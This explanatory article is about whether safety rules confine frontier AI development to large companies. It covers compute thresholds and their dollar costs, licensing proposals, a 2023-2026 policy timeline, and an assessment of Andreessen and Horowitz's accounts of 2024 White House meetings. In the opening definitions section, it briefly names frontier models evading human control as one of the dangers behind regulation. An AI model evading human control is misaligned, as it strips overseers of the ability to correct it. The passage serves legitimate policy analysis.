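# Whether governments restrict frontier AI development to large companies on safety grounds

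## What it would mean to restrict AI development to large companies

In 2024 the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz said Biden administration officials had told them the government would restrict advanced AI to a few companies under its control. In Andreessen's account to the New York Times, which the commentary site Mind Matters reproduces, the officials spoke of "two or three large companies" and no start-ups. Former officials deny that there was such a plan. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, also denies it in an interview that Fox Business covered in *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*.

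People disagree about whether safety rules for the most capable AI systems keep new companies out of the field, and whether they are meant to. People on all sides speak of "restricting" AI to large companies, but they use the word for different things, from an outright legal ban to the high cost of computing.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one in 2026. Some policy writers also include danger in the definition. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, reserve "frontier" for highly capable foundation models that could threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. A foundation model is one trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. They chose the word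 "could" because they want duties to apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. They concede that the definition is too imprecise for a statute, and suggest the amount of computing used in training as a first way to identify the models it should cover.

Training compute is the amount of computing used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, so 10^26 FLOP is a number of operations written as 1 followed by 26 zeros. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Lawmakers like these thresholds because a developer can work out a model's training compute before training begins. Their weakness, which Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge, is that good data and clever algorithms can produce a leading model with less compute.

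An incumbent here means an established developer of frontier models, or a large technology company that funds one. OpenAI and Anthropic are incumbents by this definition, though both are young and the press still sometimes calls them startups. A startup means a young company that depends largely on investors' money and is not yet an incumbent. A few startups train large models. Many more build products on models that other companies have trained, and a rule about training may never apply to them.

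Some of those startups depend on open-weight models. Training a model produces a set of numbers called weights, and a developer who publishes them lets anyone with the hardware run and alter the model. Axios noted in *AI's manifesto war* (2026) that open weights can keep a few companies from monopolizing AI. Publishing weights also spreads the model's capabilities and lets users remove its safeguards. Much of the security case for limits, and much of the fear that limits would harm competition, concerns open weights.

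### Five meanings of "restrict"

The simplest way to restrict development is to ban small developers. Under such a law, a company below a certain size, or not on an approved list, could not train a frontier model, however careful it was. Andreessen describes this arrangement.

A licence that only large firms can obtain has a similar effect. Licensing forbids an activity until a public authority permits it, whereas a reporting duty obliges a developer to tell the authorities something but leaves it free to carry on. Anderljung and colleagues treat registration and reporting as one building block of regulation, and discuss licences separately as one possible way to enforce safety standards. A licensing law can exclude small firms without mentioning size, because only rich companies will qualify if the conditions include a hardened data centre and a large safety staff.

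The effect therefore depends on the conditions, which can vary widely, as two American proposals from late 2026 show. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would instead license companies. A company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, while a smaller one could get its charter from a new federal authority (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). This size test makes entry harder for large companies. But even small companies would need an independent chief safety officer, and the framework doesn't define "AI company".

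A duty that applies only to large firms is nearly the opposite of a ban on smaller ones. Anthropic proposed such a duty in 2026. The law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the company's framework covers a developer of very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A startup below both thresholds could train the largest model it could afford and have no duties under the framework. Altman has taken a similar position. According to Fox Business, he told his interviewer that guardrails on the most powerful systems "should only affect OpenAI and a small handful of others". In a short conversation, people may mistake a proposal to regulate only a few companies for a proposal to allow only those companies to develop frontier AI.

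A rule that imposes the same duty on every firm can still favour large ones, because compliance has fixed costs. If compliance costs $3 million a year whatever the size of the firm, it takes 0.3% of the budget of a developer spending $1 billion and 10% of the budget of one spending $30 million. Andreessen made this complaint a year before the White House meetings. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that big companies want "a government-protected cartel", a market in which an AI company needs "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people" to operate. Large companies that lobby for a rule because it burdens smaller rivals more are engaged in regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry, or part of it, shapes regulation for its own benefit.

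Last, the price of computing can concentrate development in large companies. If a competitive model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, few companies will train one even where no law restricts them. These causes of concentration have different remedies. A legislature can repeal a ban or exempt small firms from a uniform duty, but neither step lowers the price of computing.

### Building a model and using one

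All five concern who may build models. Governments can also limit who may use them, and the most forceful American interventions of 2026 did this. In June the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad rollout of its GPT-5.6 model, and a similar directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Axios reported in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The limits affected two of the largest developers and their customers. Startups whose products ran on Fable 5 had a serious problem, even though they were still allowed to train models, while startups with their own models were unaffected.

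Restrictions on building models are hard to separate from restrictions on using them in two cases. The first is pre-release review, in which the government tests a model before the developer makes it available to others. Where release depends on the result, a company may earn nothing from a trained model while it waits, and an incumbent with other products on sale can wait longer than a startup with a year's cash. The second is open weights. A developer that has published a model's weights no longer controls who runs it, so a government that wants to limit use has to stop publication, which also keeps the model from the small companies that would have built on it.

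Pacing, a proposal that gained ground in the autumn of 2026, would have frontier developers slow their capability gains together, with or without government rules. This differs from restricting who may develop AI, though a shared limit on speed might well protect whichever developer is ahead.

### Intent, design and effect

Andreessen's claim is about what officials intended. The best evidence of intent is documents from the time, such as memos, drafts and meeting notes, followed by the testimony of several people who were present. Recollections from people with money at stake deserve less weight, which applies to both Andreessen, who invests in startups, and Altman, who runs an incumbent. Companies' intentions are also hard to establish. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering";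 Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and his chief executive were sincere. Studying a bill would not settle which of these judgments of character is right.

Design is what a rule requires on its face. The evidence for it is the rule's text, which sets out which companies are covered, whether they need permission to go ahead, and what exemptions and penalties apply. Design is much easier to establish than the other two.

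A rule's effect is what happens to companies after it comes into force. To show that a rule kept startups out, researchers would want the number of new developers before and after it, the number of permissions granted and refused, the waiting times, and compliance costs as a share of budgets. They would also need a comparison with a place or period without the rule, because the effects of chip prices could otherwise be mistaken for effects of the rule.

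A policy's design can differ from its effect. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order of 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary pre-release review for "covered frontier models." The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. But Techdirt reported that some critics argue the secrecy of the review process gives larger companies an advantage, and Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's compulsory approvals would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing. If they are right, a licensing system existed in practice even though the order disclaimed one.

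### Turning FLOP into dollars

Compute thresholds sound abstract, but they convert into money with a little arithmetic. Take a chip that delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. For a training run of 10^26 FLOP:

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 = about 69 million chip-hours
- 69 million × $2 an hour = about $140 million

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy roughly 32,000 chips for 90 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs a tenth of that computing time, about 6.9 million chip-hours, and costs about $14 million.

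The calculation assumes that the chips are Nvidia H100s, which are widely used in data centres, running at about 40% of their theoretical peak speed. It also assumes that the developer rents them and that the run succeeds the first time. It leaves out staff, data and all the experiments before the final run, so it gives only a minimum cost of becoming a frontier developer.

Two dollars an hour is now on the low side for renting an H100. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts one-year contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. The firm's broader composite, in the *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, showed $2.82 in November 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones.

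| Price basis | Per chip-hour | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure | $2.00 | $139 million | $14 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $163 million | $16 million |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $190 million | $19 million |
| Composite, November 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.82 | $196 million | $20 million |
| Advertised median, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $245 million | $25 million |

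Sources disagree about the recent trend in H100 rents. Andreessen's own firm, citing Ornn Data, reported that they had risen 35% since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, but the SemiAnalysis composite was also $2.82 in January. The composite has fallen since the second half of 2023, when it averaged $6.62. At that price, 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $460 million. SemiAnalysis also found that on-demand chips of every type were sold out in early 2026, so a startup with enough money might still have been unable to rent them.

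A threshold of 10^26 FLOP exempts any company that cannot spend well over $100 million on a single training run. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which covers companies that can spend about $20 million. The choice of threshold roughly determines how large a company must be for the rule to cover it, and that size changes with the price of computing.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

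- **July 2023:** Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration.
- **October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which includes reporting duties for developers of the largest models.
- **May 2024:** Andreessen and Horowitz meet senior White House staff.
- **August 2024:** The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
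- **September 2024:** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes a bill that would have mandated safety tests for the most powerful models.
- **Late 2024:** Altman denies that the Biden administration planned to limit AI to a few companies.
- **January 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.
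- **December 2025:** New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs the order that creates voluntary pre-release review.
- **June 2026:** The administration limits access to new Anthropic and OpenAI models.
- **14 September 2026:** News emerges of a Senate draft that would let Washington block unsafe models, which Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
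- **29 September 2026:** Trump and six technology chiefs sign a voluntary safety accord, one that Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes as leaving the door open to regulation.
- **November 2026:** Democrats win both houses of Congress, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report an exit poll in which over half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.
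- **December 2026:** Three frontier AI bills are on the table in Congress, all of which would give the government power to block dangerous models.

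## What was said in the White House meetings of 2024

In May 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz went to Washington to talk to the Biden administration about AI. Nearly everything publicly known about what officials told them comes from the two men, who described the trip at least five times between July 2024 and February 2026. In some of these accounts, officials said the government would not allow AI startups. In the earliest, Horowitz said only that officials believed startups would not matter.

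Andreessen said in November 2024 that the meetings took place "this spring", and two months later he named the month as May 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Marc Andreessen Bet Big on Trump to Ward Off Tech’s Detractors* (2025) agrees on the year. Some secondary reports put the trip in 2023, but Andreessen's statements rule that out. The date matters because the administration was still deciding in May 2024 what to do about open-weight models, although Biden's executive order on AI was already seven months old.

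They tried to see Biden and failed. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* transcribes a passage in which they list the officials they did meet, including Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. In the published accounts, they do not attribute the remarks that alarmed them to any of these officials.

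### The tellings in order

In *Trump Vs. Biden*, a 16 July episode of their podcast, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) explained why they were endorsing Trump. Fortune reported the next day that Andreessen accused the Biden administration of setting up "an OPEC of AI" through its executive order, then asked, "Is this ignorance or is this malevolence?" He meant that officials might not understand the effect of their policy, or might be creating a cartel on purpose.

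In the same episode, the investors said they had warned officials that regulating AI as a technology, rather than its uses, could end with the government banning kinds of mathematics. By Andreessen's account, which he introduced with the words "This was verbatim", an official replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era, that the research had vanished, and that "we will classify any area of math" that seemed to be heading somewhere bad.

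In a passage that Techdirt also transcribed, Horowitz compared the White House with Trump and complained that officials there thought they knew a great deal. He said sarcastically that "they know that startups aren't going to be important" and that they also knew only a few companies would be able to field big models. He added that they had apparently never heard of distillation, a technique for training a small, cheap model on the outputs of a large one.

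Andreessen described an explicit prohibition in his next account, on The Joe Rogan Experience's *#2234* (2024), released on 26 November, three weeks after Trump won the election. He called the spring meetings the most alarming he had ever attended. In the transcript in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*, he says officials took the investors through plans that amounted to "full government control" of a small number of large companies. He says officials told them not to start startups, because startups could not succeed and "There's no way that we're going to permit that to happen." Inside Analysis quotes the continuation, in which he put the number of companies at two or three. Rogan asked what a person does after a meeting like that, and Andreessen answered, "You endorse Donald Trump." Power Line's *Is It Still a Conspiracy Theory If It’s True*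 (2024) reproduces a post that spread this clip with a caption about regulatory capture.

In December Andreessen spoke to the journalist Bari Weiss for The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) quotes him as saying that officials told the investors "flat out" not to fund AI startups. In this version, officials also promised to put the chosen companies in a "government cocoon", protect them from competition and dictate what they did. TechCrunch says he came away believing officials wanted only a couple of cooperative companies to thrive.

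The fullest version is Marc Andreessen's New York Times interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, which first aired on 17 January 2025 (Interesting Times with Ross Douthat, *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms*, 2025). In the extract in Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*, Andreessen says "very senior people in the White House" described an agenda that would run into a second Biden term. They told him that startups were finished and that the days when people could write code and release it on the internet were over. Andreessen says he and Horowitz asked how anyone could ban open-source AI when it was only mathematics and code. The officials replied with the physics comparison and said the government would do it again "If we need to do that for math or A.I."

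Horowitz told the story again more than a year later. AWG (2026) interviewed him on 13 February 2026 for *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* and asked about plans to classify advances in AI. Horowitz recalled that he had raised the point himself, telling an official that restricting models meant outlawing some mathematics. The official, whom he did not name, answered, "Yes, we can do that." The official also mentioned nuclear physics in the 1940s and said that some of it was still secret. Horowitz did not mention startups in this answer, but the question was not about them.

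| Telling | Who spoke for the government | What would happen to startups | Status of the words about startups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own podcast, July 2024 (Horowitz) | "The White House" | They would not be important | His description of officials' beliefs |
| Rogan, November 2024 (Andreessen) | "They" | They could not succeed, and the government would not permit them | Summary that opens with "Basically" |
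| Weiss, December 2024 (Andreessen) | "They" | Investors should not fund them; two or three protected companies would remain | "Flat out" for the advice on funding; "basically" for the cocoon |
| Douthat, January 2025 (Andreessen) | "Very senior people" | "There will be no start-ups" | Printed as direct speech |
| AWG, February 2026 (Horowitz) | One unnamed man | Not discussed | None |

### How far the tellings agree

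The account of the physics exchange seems fairly reliable. Both men say that the investors brought up mathematics and that an official responded by pointing to nuclear secrecy, and they have no obvious reason to have both made it up. But the strength of the threat varies between tellings. In the July 2024 version the official says the government *will* classify areas of mathematics, in January 2025 he says it will *if it needs to*, and in February 2026 he says it *can*. The July version is the harshest, and the only one Andreessen says is verbatim. A person can remember the gist of a shocking remark and still get the verb wrong, and here the verb determines whether the official was describing a plan or boasting about the government's powers.

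The claim about startups is less consistent. In July, Horowitz described officials as predicting that only a few companies would be able to build the largest models, presumably because of the cost, and concluding that startups would not count for much. His reply about distillation makes sense only as an answer to a prediction, because a cheaper method would help small companies that couldn't afford to compete but not companies that the government was going to make illegal.

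Horowitz went on to compare the administration's approach to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build one that nobody could control. So he thought officials were inclined to prohibit things. But he hedged the comparison, calling it "a little bit this approach to AI", and it was about speculative dangers, not the size of companies.

Andreessen's question about ignorance or malevolence is also hard to reconcile with the later accounts. If senior officials had told him in May that they intended to allow only two or three companies, he had no reason to wonder in July whether they were building a cartel deliberately. The question may have been rhetorical, and the articles in Fortune and Techdirt could not quote everything from a 90-minute podcast. But neither article quotes anything from that episode resembling the refusal of permission that he described to Rogan in November, though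 it would have been the most newsworthy statement in the episode.

The Rogan version includes both a forecast that startups cannot succeed and a statement that the government will not permit them to. An official who planned a ban would hardly need to add that the companies would fail anyway. In the Weiss version, the advice not to fund startups is also what a person might tell an investor he thought was about to lose money.

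It is also unclear who the speakers were. TechCrunch reports that Andreessen told Weiss about young staff who were "radicalized" and "out for blood". A month later he told Douthat that the speakers were very senior and belonged to the "inner core". He may have been describing different people or different meetings. A threat from the chief of staff would be much stronger evidence of government policy than the same threat from a junior aide, but we can't tell from his accounts how senior the speakers were.

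Other people's retellings have made the wording look firmer than it was. MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026), which revived the story during the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic, presents the cocoon remark as something Biden officials said, although Andreessen had qualified it with "basically". Inside Analysis wrote that officials had told him "point blank". The Times also added the quotation marks in the Douthat interview when it put the conversation into print. In March 2025, The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025) played a clip, apparently from the same recording, in which Andreessen reports what "their response to us was" and continues in the officials' voice, as people do when they summarize a conversation.

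### The case for believing Andreessen

Still, several facts support his account. Two people attended, and both have told the story publicly. They began about two months after the trip, while Biden was still running for a second term and his officials were still in their jobs. They named three of the most powerful people they had met, any of whom could have contradicted them.

Andreessen and Horowitz also acted as though they were alarmed, which suggests they probably didn't knowingly invent the conversation. Andreessen had backed the Democratic candidate in five earlier presidential elections, from Bill Clinton's in 1996 to Hillary Clinton's in 2016. In 2024 he gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump, according to The Free Press. Horowitz apologized to his mother on the podcast for endorsing Trump.

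The Biden administration's moderate public record doesn't refute Marc Andreessen's account either. TechCrunch correctly pointed out that the administration's published measures were much less drastic than the plan he described. But in the version he gave Ross Douthat, the agenda extended into a second term that Biden never had, and the first-term record can't rule out that the administration intended to be stricter then.

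The strongest support comes from Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser for AI, whom Klein interviewed in the same episode. He argued that AI was the first revolutionary technology in a long time that the Department of Defense had not funded, unlike nuclear weapons, space and the early internet. Funding those technologies had given officials knowledge of them and the power to shape them, and by default they had neither in AI. Someone who thought this way could easily have cited nuclear physics when an investor told him that the government couldn't control mathematics. Buchanan also said that the administration's national security memorandum of October 2024 offered AI companies help in protecting their systems from spies. An investor in rival companies might well interpret such an offer as a cocoon.

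This evidence makes it likely that some disturbing conversation took place. The claim that officials said the government would forbid startups has much less support, because it depends on Andreessen's memory.

### Altman's denial

Weiss put the claim to Sam Altman in a later episode of the same podcast. According to Fox Business, he replied, "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," and said that regulation which reduced competition in AI would be "a very bad thing". Weiss then asked whether OpenAI and other companies had met the administration to discuss such an arrangement. Altman said OpenAI had met with officials and other companies, but that nobody had ever proposed letting only a few companies build AI in return for obedience.

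Altman wasn't at Andreessen's meeting, but he can say what officials told OpenAI, which has some bearing on whether a plan existed. A scheme to confine AI to two or three companies would almost certainly have included OpenAI, the best-known developer at the time, and would eventually have needed its cooperation. If officials were describing the scheme to visiting investors as settled, it is odd that they had not mentioned it to the company that stood to gain most. It's not impossible, since they may have wanted to keep the scheme secret from the companies until after the election.

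He had a strong commercial reason to deny it, because an admission would have made OpenAI a partner in a government cartel, but he had little political reason to protect Biden. TechCrunch reported that month that he had promised $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and in the same interview with Weiss he said he doubted the Biden administration was competent enough to run such a scheme. He made an exception for Raimondo, one of the three officials the investors had named, and called her "fantastic".

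Altman had also said something similar before there was any accusation. When Biden signed the executive order in October 2023, Altman praised parts of it and warned against slowing innovation by smaller companies and research teams. That is consistent with his denial, though an incumbent can publicly support small companies without giving anything up.

### Buchanan's answer

Klein played Andreessen's account to Buchanan and asked whether he had been part of that conversation. "I met with him once," Buchanan said, adding that he didn't know exactly. Klein asked whether the account described his conversation with Andreessen. Buchanan replied that Andreessen "talked about concerns related to startups and competitiveness and the like", then turned to the administration's record.

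This is a weaker denial than Altman's, even though Buchanan was much better placed to give one. He argued that the administration's policies showed a wish for a dynamic market, but he did not say that nobody in his meeting threatened to ban startups. The executive order had a long section on competition, a White House memo on buying AI told agencies to use a wide variety of vendors, and the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidized chip-making, also had provisions on competition. Former officials are often reluctant to discuss what was said in private meetings, so his silence on the details does not show that anyone made the threat. Nothing he said identifies him as the man in Horowitz's story either.

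He then made a concession that closely fits Horowitz's July version. He said that scaling laws would push AI towards big companies, and that the administration had tried to push the other way. Scaling laws are the observed tendency of models to improve predictably as developers train them with more computing and data. If improvement depends on spending, the companies that spend the most pull ahead. So the government's top AI adviser did hold the belief that Horowitz complained about, or something near it, but he saw the push towards big companies as a problem that policy should counteract. Another official might have expressed the same belief without mentioning the administration's efforts to counteract it.

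Klein then suggested that Andreessen was really arguing with people in the AI safety community. They had told Klein that governments would eventually have to control the most powerful models, and could not do so if anyone could run the weights at home. Klein said he had not necessarily heard this view from the Biden administration.

According to Buchanan's reply, the administration had no answer on open weights when Biden signed the order in October 2023. It asked for public comments and, in about July 2024, published its conclusion that there was not yet evidence to justify constraining open-weight models, though the government should keep watching them. Andreessen's meeting took place about two months earlier, in May. Any official who told him then that the days of releasing code on the internet were over was speaking before the administration published its decision, which contradicted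 that claim. The published decision is the best documentary evidence against a settled plan, at least for open weights, though the word "yet" left a later restriction possible.

### Whether the large companies asked for it

Buchanan also rejected the idea that the large AI companies had written the administration's rules, calling the claim of regulatory capture "simply not true". He said the closest the administration came to regulation was ordering developers to share with the government the results of safety tests they had already promised to do. He said the order applied in practice only to the top couple of labs, which "never knew that was coming" and were not all pleased.

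In his experience, the labs made few specific policy requests. They told him that something very powerful was coming sooner than he thought, and that the government should prepare. If they wanted anything in particular, it was electricity, because data centres need a lot of it and power was hard to get in the United States.

This evidence carries some weight because it comes from the person who would have received such requests at the White House, but a company could have lobbied Congress or the Commerce Department without his knowing. It also does little to rebut Andreessen's claim about the meetings, because officials might prefer to deal with three companies instead of thirty for their own reasons, such as ease of supervision. Andreessen tends to combine two separate accusations, that the companies captured the government and that officials preferred to deal with only a few companies.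 His reference to an "OPEC of AI" in July 2024 extends the complaint about a cartel that he had been making since 2023, before he met with Zients or Sullivan.

### What the witnesses stood to gain

Andreessen and Horowitz make their living from startups. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published eleven days before the podcast, they wrote that "bad government policies are now the #1 threat" to startups (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). TechCrunch lists the AI companies xAI, Mistral and Character.AI among their firm's investments. A rule that confined advanced AI to two or three developers could have wiped out much of the value of those investments.

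Andreessen's interests extend beyond "little tech". The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that tracks business influence on government, lists OpenAI among his firm's holdings and notes that he sits on the board of Meta. OpenAI might have gained from a closed market. But a ban on open release would have hurt Meta despite its size, since Buchanan named it among the companies that published their models' weights. On balance, Andreessen had strong reasons to oppose the plan he described, and therefore to describe it in alarming terms.

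By November 2024 he also had political reasons for giving this account. It explained why he had backed Trump after usually supporting Democrats, and a threat to American innovation was a more attractive reason than a tax on investors. In July he had called a proposed 25% tax on unrealized capital gains "the final straw" and said it would put an end to venture capital. On Rogan's show he cited the AI meeting as what made a person endorse Trump. Both explanations may be true.

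Cryptocurrency mattered to the two men at least as much. According to a Revolving Door Project profile, each gave $2.5 million to a Trump-aligned group and $12.5 million to a political fund for the cryptocurrency industry. Andreessen told Douthat that he and Horowitz decided to enter politics when officials threatened to do to AI what they had done to crypto. He therefore went into the May meetings expecting an attack, which made him more likely to hear what officials said as a threat.

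At the time of the Weiss interview, Andreessen was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, and helping to interview candidates for jobs in the new administration. He and his wife were also small early investors in The Free Press, as it disclosed. By early 2026, his firm was regularly the first outside call for top White House officials considering moves that might affect AI companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). The later tellings therefore date from a time when the story was useful to him, though this doesn't show that he lied.

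Techdirt goes further and argues that the two investors never cared about AI policy, only about access to power. It cites Jason Calacanis, another technology investor, who explained Silicon Valley's anger at the Biden administration by saying that "Biden didn't return their calls." It adds that neither of the two has publicly regretted his choice, although the Trump administration imposed tighter controls on frontier models in 2026 than Biden did. Their silence suggests that government control bothers them less when it comes from a friendly government. But Calacanis was speaking about investors in general, and the two could have mainly wanted access and still reported the conversation accurately.

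Horowitz may be the most informative witness because his interests match Andreessen's almost exactly. He owns the same kind of assets, endorsed the same candidate and donated the same amounts. Yet his own two accounts are milder than Andreessen's. In one, officials make a confident prediction about startups, and in the other, an official claims the power to classify mathematics. If self-interest alone shaped these accounts, both partners ought to have exaggerated to the same degree.

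Buchanan had an interest in defending his record, and he approached Klein after leaving office. As Klein noted, Buchanan was not working for an AI company, which sets him apart from everyone else who has testified.

### Plan, opinion or forecast

Andreessen prefers to read the officials' remarks as a stated plan, which is the reading that requires the most to be true. To keep all but two or three companies from building advanced AI, the administration would have needed a licensing law or some comparable power that it did not claim in its executive order. Such work usually involves lawyers, drafts and several departments. It would have been strange for the administration to reveal the plan to two hostile investors before OpenAI heard of it, and stranger for it to decline to restrict open weights in a report two months later. A few officials waiting for a second term could still have had such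 a plan in mind, but a plan that existed only in their minds would be difficult to distinguish from an opinion.

One official may have been speaking for himself. In Horowitz's last account, a single man gave a provocative reply to a provocative question. An aide who believed that AI was as dangerous as nuclear weapons might have said that the government would never allow hundreds of companies to build it, and he might have said "we" when he meant himself and a few colleagues. Andreessen would then have remembered the words correctly but wrongly taken them as the administration's position. This would also explain why Buchanan defended the administration's record so confidently but said so little about the conversation.

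Andreessen could just as easily have heard a forecast as a threat. An official might have said that training costs were rising so fast that only two or three companies would be able to build the most powerful models, that the government would have to regulate those companies closely, and that he wouldn't advise investing in startups that tried to compete. That statement would contain nearly every element of Andreessen's later accounts, including the number of companies, the close control and the advice not to fund startups. It would not include a refusal of permission, but a listener who already believed that the administration had tried to kill crypto could have added that without being dishonest.

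The evidence best fits a mixture of the last two possibilities. Officials probably forecast that startups would be marginal in frontier AI, since Horowitz said so early on and Buchanan more or less agrees. One of them probably also claimed that the government could classify parts of AI research as it had classified nuclear physics. Andreessen's versions seem to combine the two remarks into a single policy. Someone in the room may still have said explicitly that the government would not permit startups. Horowitz's published accounts don't include such a statement, which is a reason to doubt it was made but doesn't rule it out.

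### Records that could settle it

Notes from the meetings would help most in resolving the question. A briefing paper that proposed limiting the number of developers would show that there was a plan. Minutes in which one person made the threat while others objected or changed the subject would suggest a personal opinion. A note such as "told them few firms will be able to afford this" would suggest a forecast. The investors may also have records. A message that either of them sent to colleagues in the week of the trip would be better evidence than anything they said on a podcast six months later, and they are free to publish one.

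Testimony from Zients, Sullivan or Raimondo would help too, especially if more than one of them testified without first comparing recollections. It would also help if Horowitz said plainly whether he personally heard an official say that the government would not permit AI startups.

Visitor logs could identify who was there. The Biden White House published its logs voluntarily, and The White House's *June 2024 Visitor Logs Records Posted* (2024) announced the release of 90,735 records for that month. The entries for May should show when the investors came, but not what anyone said. Fortune's *Elon Musk only visited White House once during Biden term* (2024) reports that the logs showed Musk in the West Wing on 13 September 2023, but reporters learned from a White House official that he had discussed AI with senior aides.

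Researchers may eventually learn more from the archives. The Obama Library's *White House Visitor Logs for Lee Raymond, Randy Randol, Rex Tillerson* lists entry records, obtained through a freedom-of-information request, for oil executives and other visitors to an earlier White House. A similar request for the May 2024 meetings could cover the logs, the officials' calendars and their briefing papers. A real plan to close the field would be most likely to appear in the briefing papers.

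## The security case for limiting who may build frontier models

The idea that AI developers should need the government's permission was already in print by May 2024, whatever officials told Andreessen and Horowitz that month. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 that included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, set out how licences for the riskiest models might work. Supporters of licensing argue for it on safety grounds and rarely say they want to exclude small companies, but the safeguards they want may reduce the number of developers.

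### The argument

Supporters argue that some models could help people cause harm on a very large scale, for instance with new biological weapons or attacks on computer systems. Developers may not know in advance which models those are. Scaling laws predict overall performance, but Anderljung and colleagues point out that particular abilities can appear abruptly. Users also find more abilities after release, by connecting a model to other software or telling it to reason step by step. A regulator that waits for proof of danger may therefore act too late.

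On this view, the danger also grows with the number of people who can build or copy a model. Running a frontier model costs far less than training one, so far more people could misuse one than could make one. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although later work found the imitation weaker than the original. Spies and criminals may also steal weights, which would give them a trained model without paying for the training. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to approve models much as aviation regulators approve aircraft, notes that the weights amount to a single computer file.

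Supporters of limits also argue that governments can inspect and secure a few developers better than many, because each new developer brings data centres, employees and model designs that inspectors have to understand. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees around 30,000 medical products, whereas a frontier AI regulator would oversee only a few projects at a time. *Certified Safe* also argues that competition tempts developers to skimp on testing, and that the temptation will grow as more developers compete.

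A limit has to be enforceable, and supporters argue that this one would be because training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much money. Code is easy to copy, but a training run of 10^26 FLOP occupies tens of thousands of advanced chips for months, and a company would struggle to buy, house and power them in secret.

Finally, supporters hold that concentrated power is the lesser danger, or at least one that governments know how to manage. They reason that a government can break up a monopoly even ten years late, but can't retrieve model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Anderljung and colleagues suggest action against abuses of market dominance and public support for wide access to low-risk systems.

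### How a licence would work

A developer could need permission at either of two stages. A deployment licence would let it release a model widely once it had shown that the model met safety standards, much as a drug company must present test results before it sells a drug. A development licence would be required before training. Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons for the earlier check: someone may steal a model before its release, employees and testers use models long before the public does, and a company may keep a model to itself and sell only what it produces. Conditions for a development licence might include protection against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. American law already requires permission this early in a few fields. Aircraft builders need a special certificate to fly an experimental plane, and most laboratories that handle certain pathogens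 must register with the government and accept inspections.

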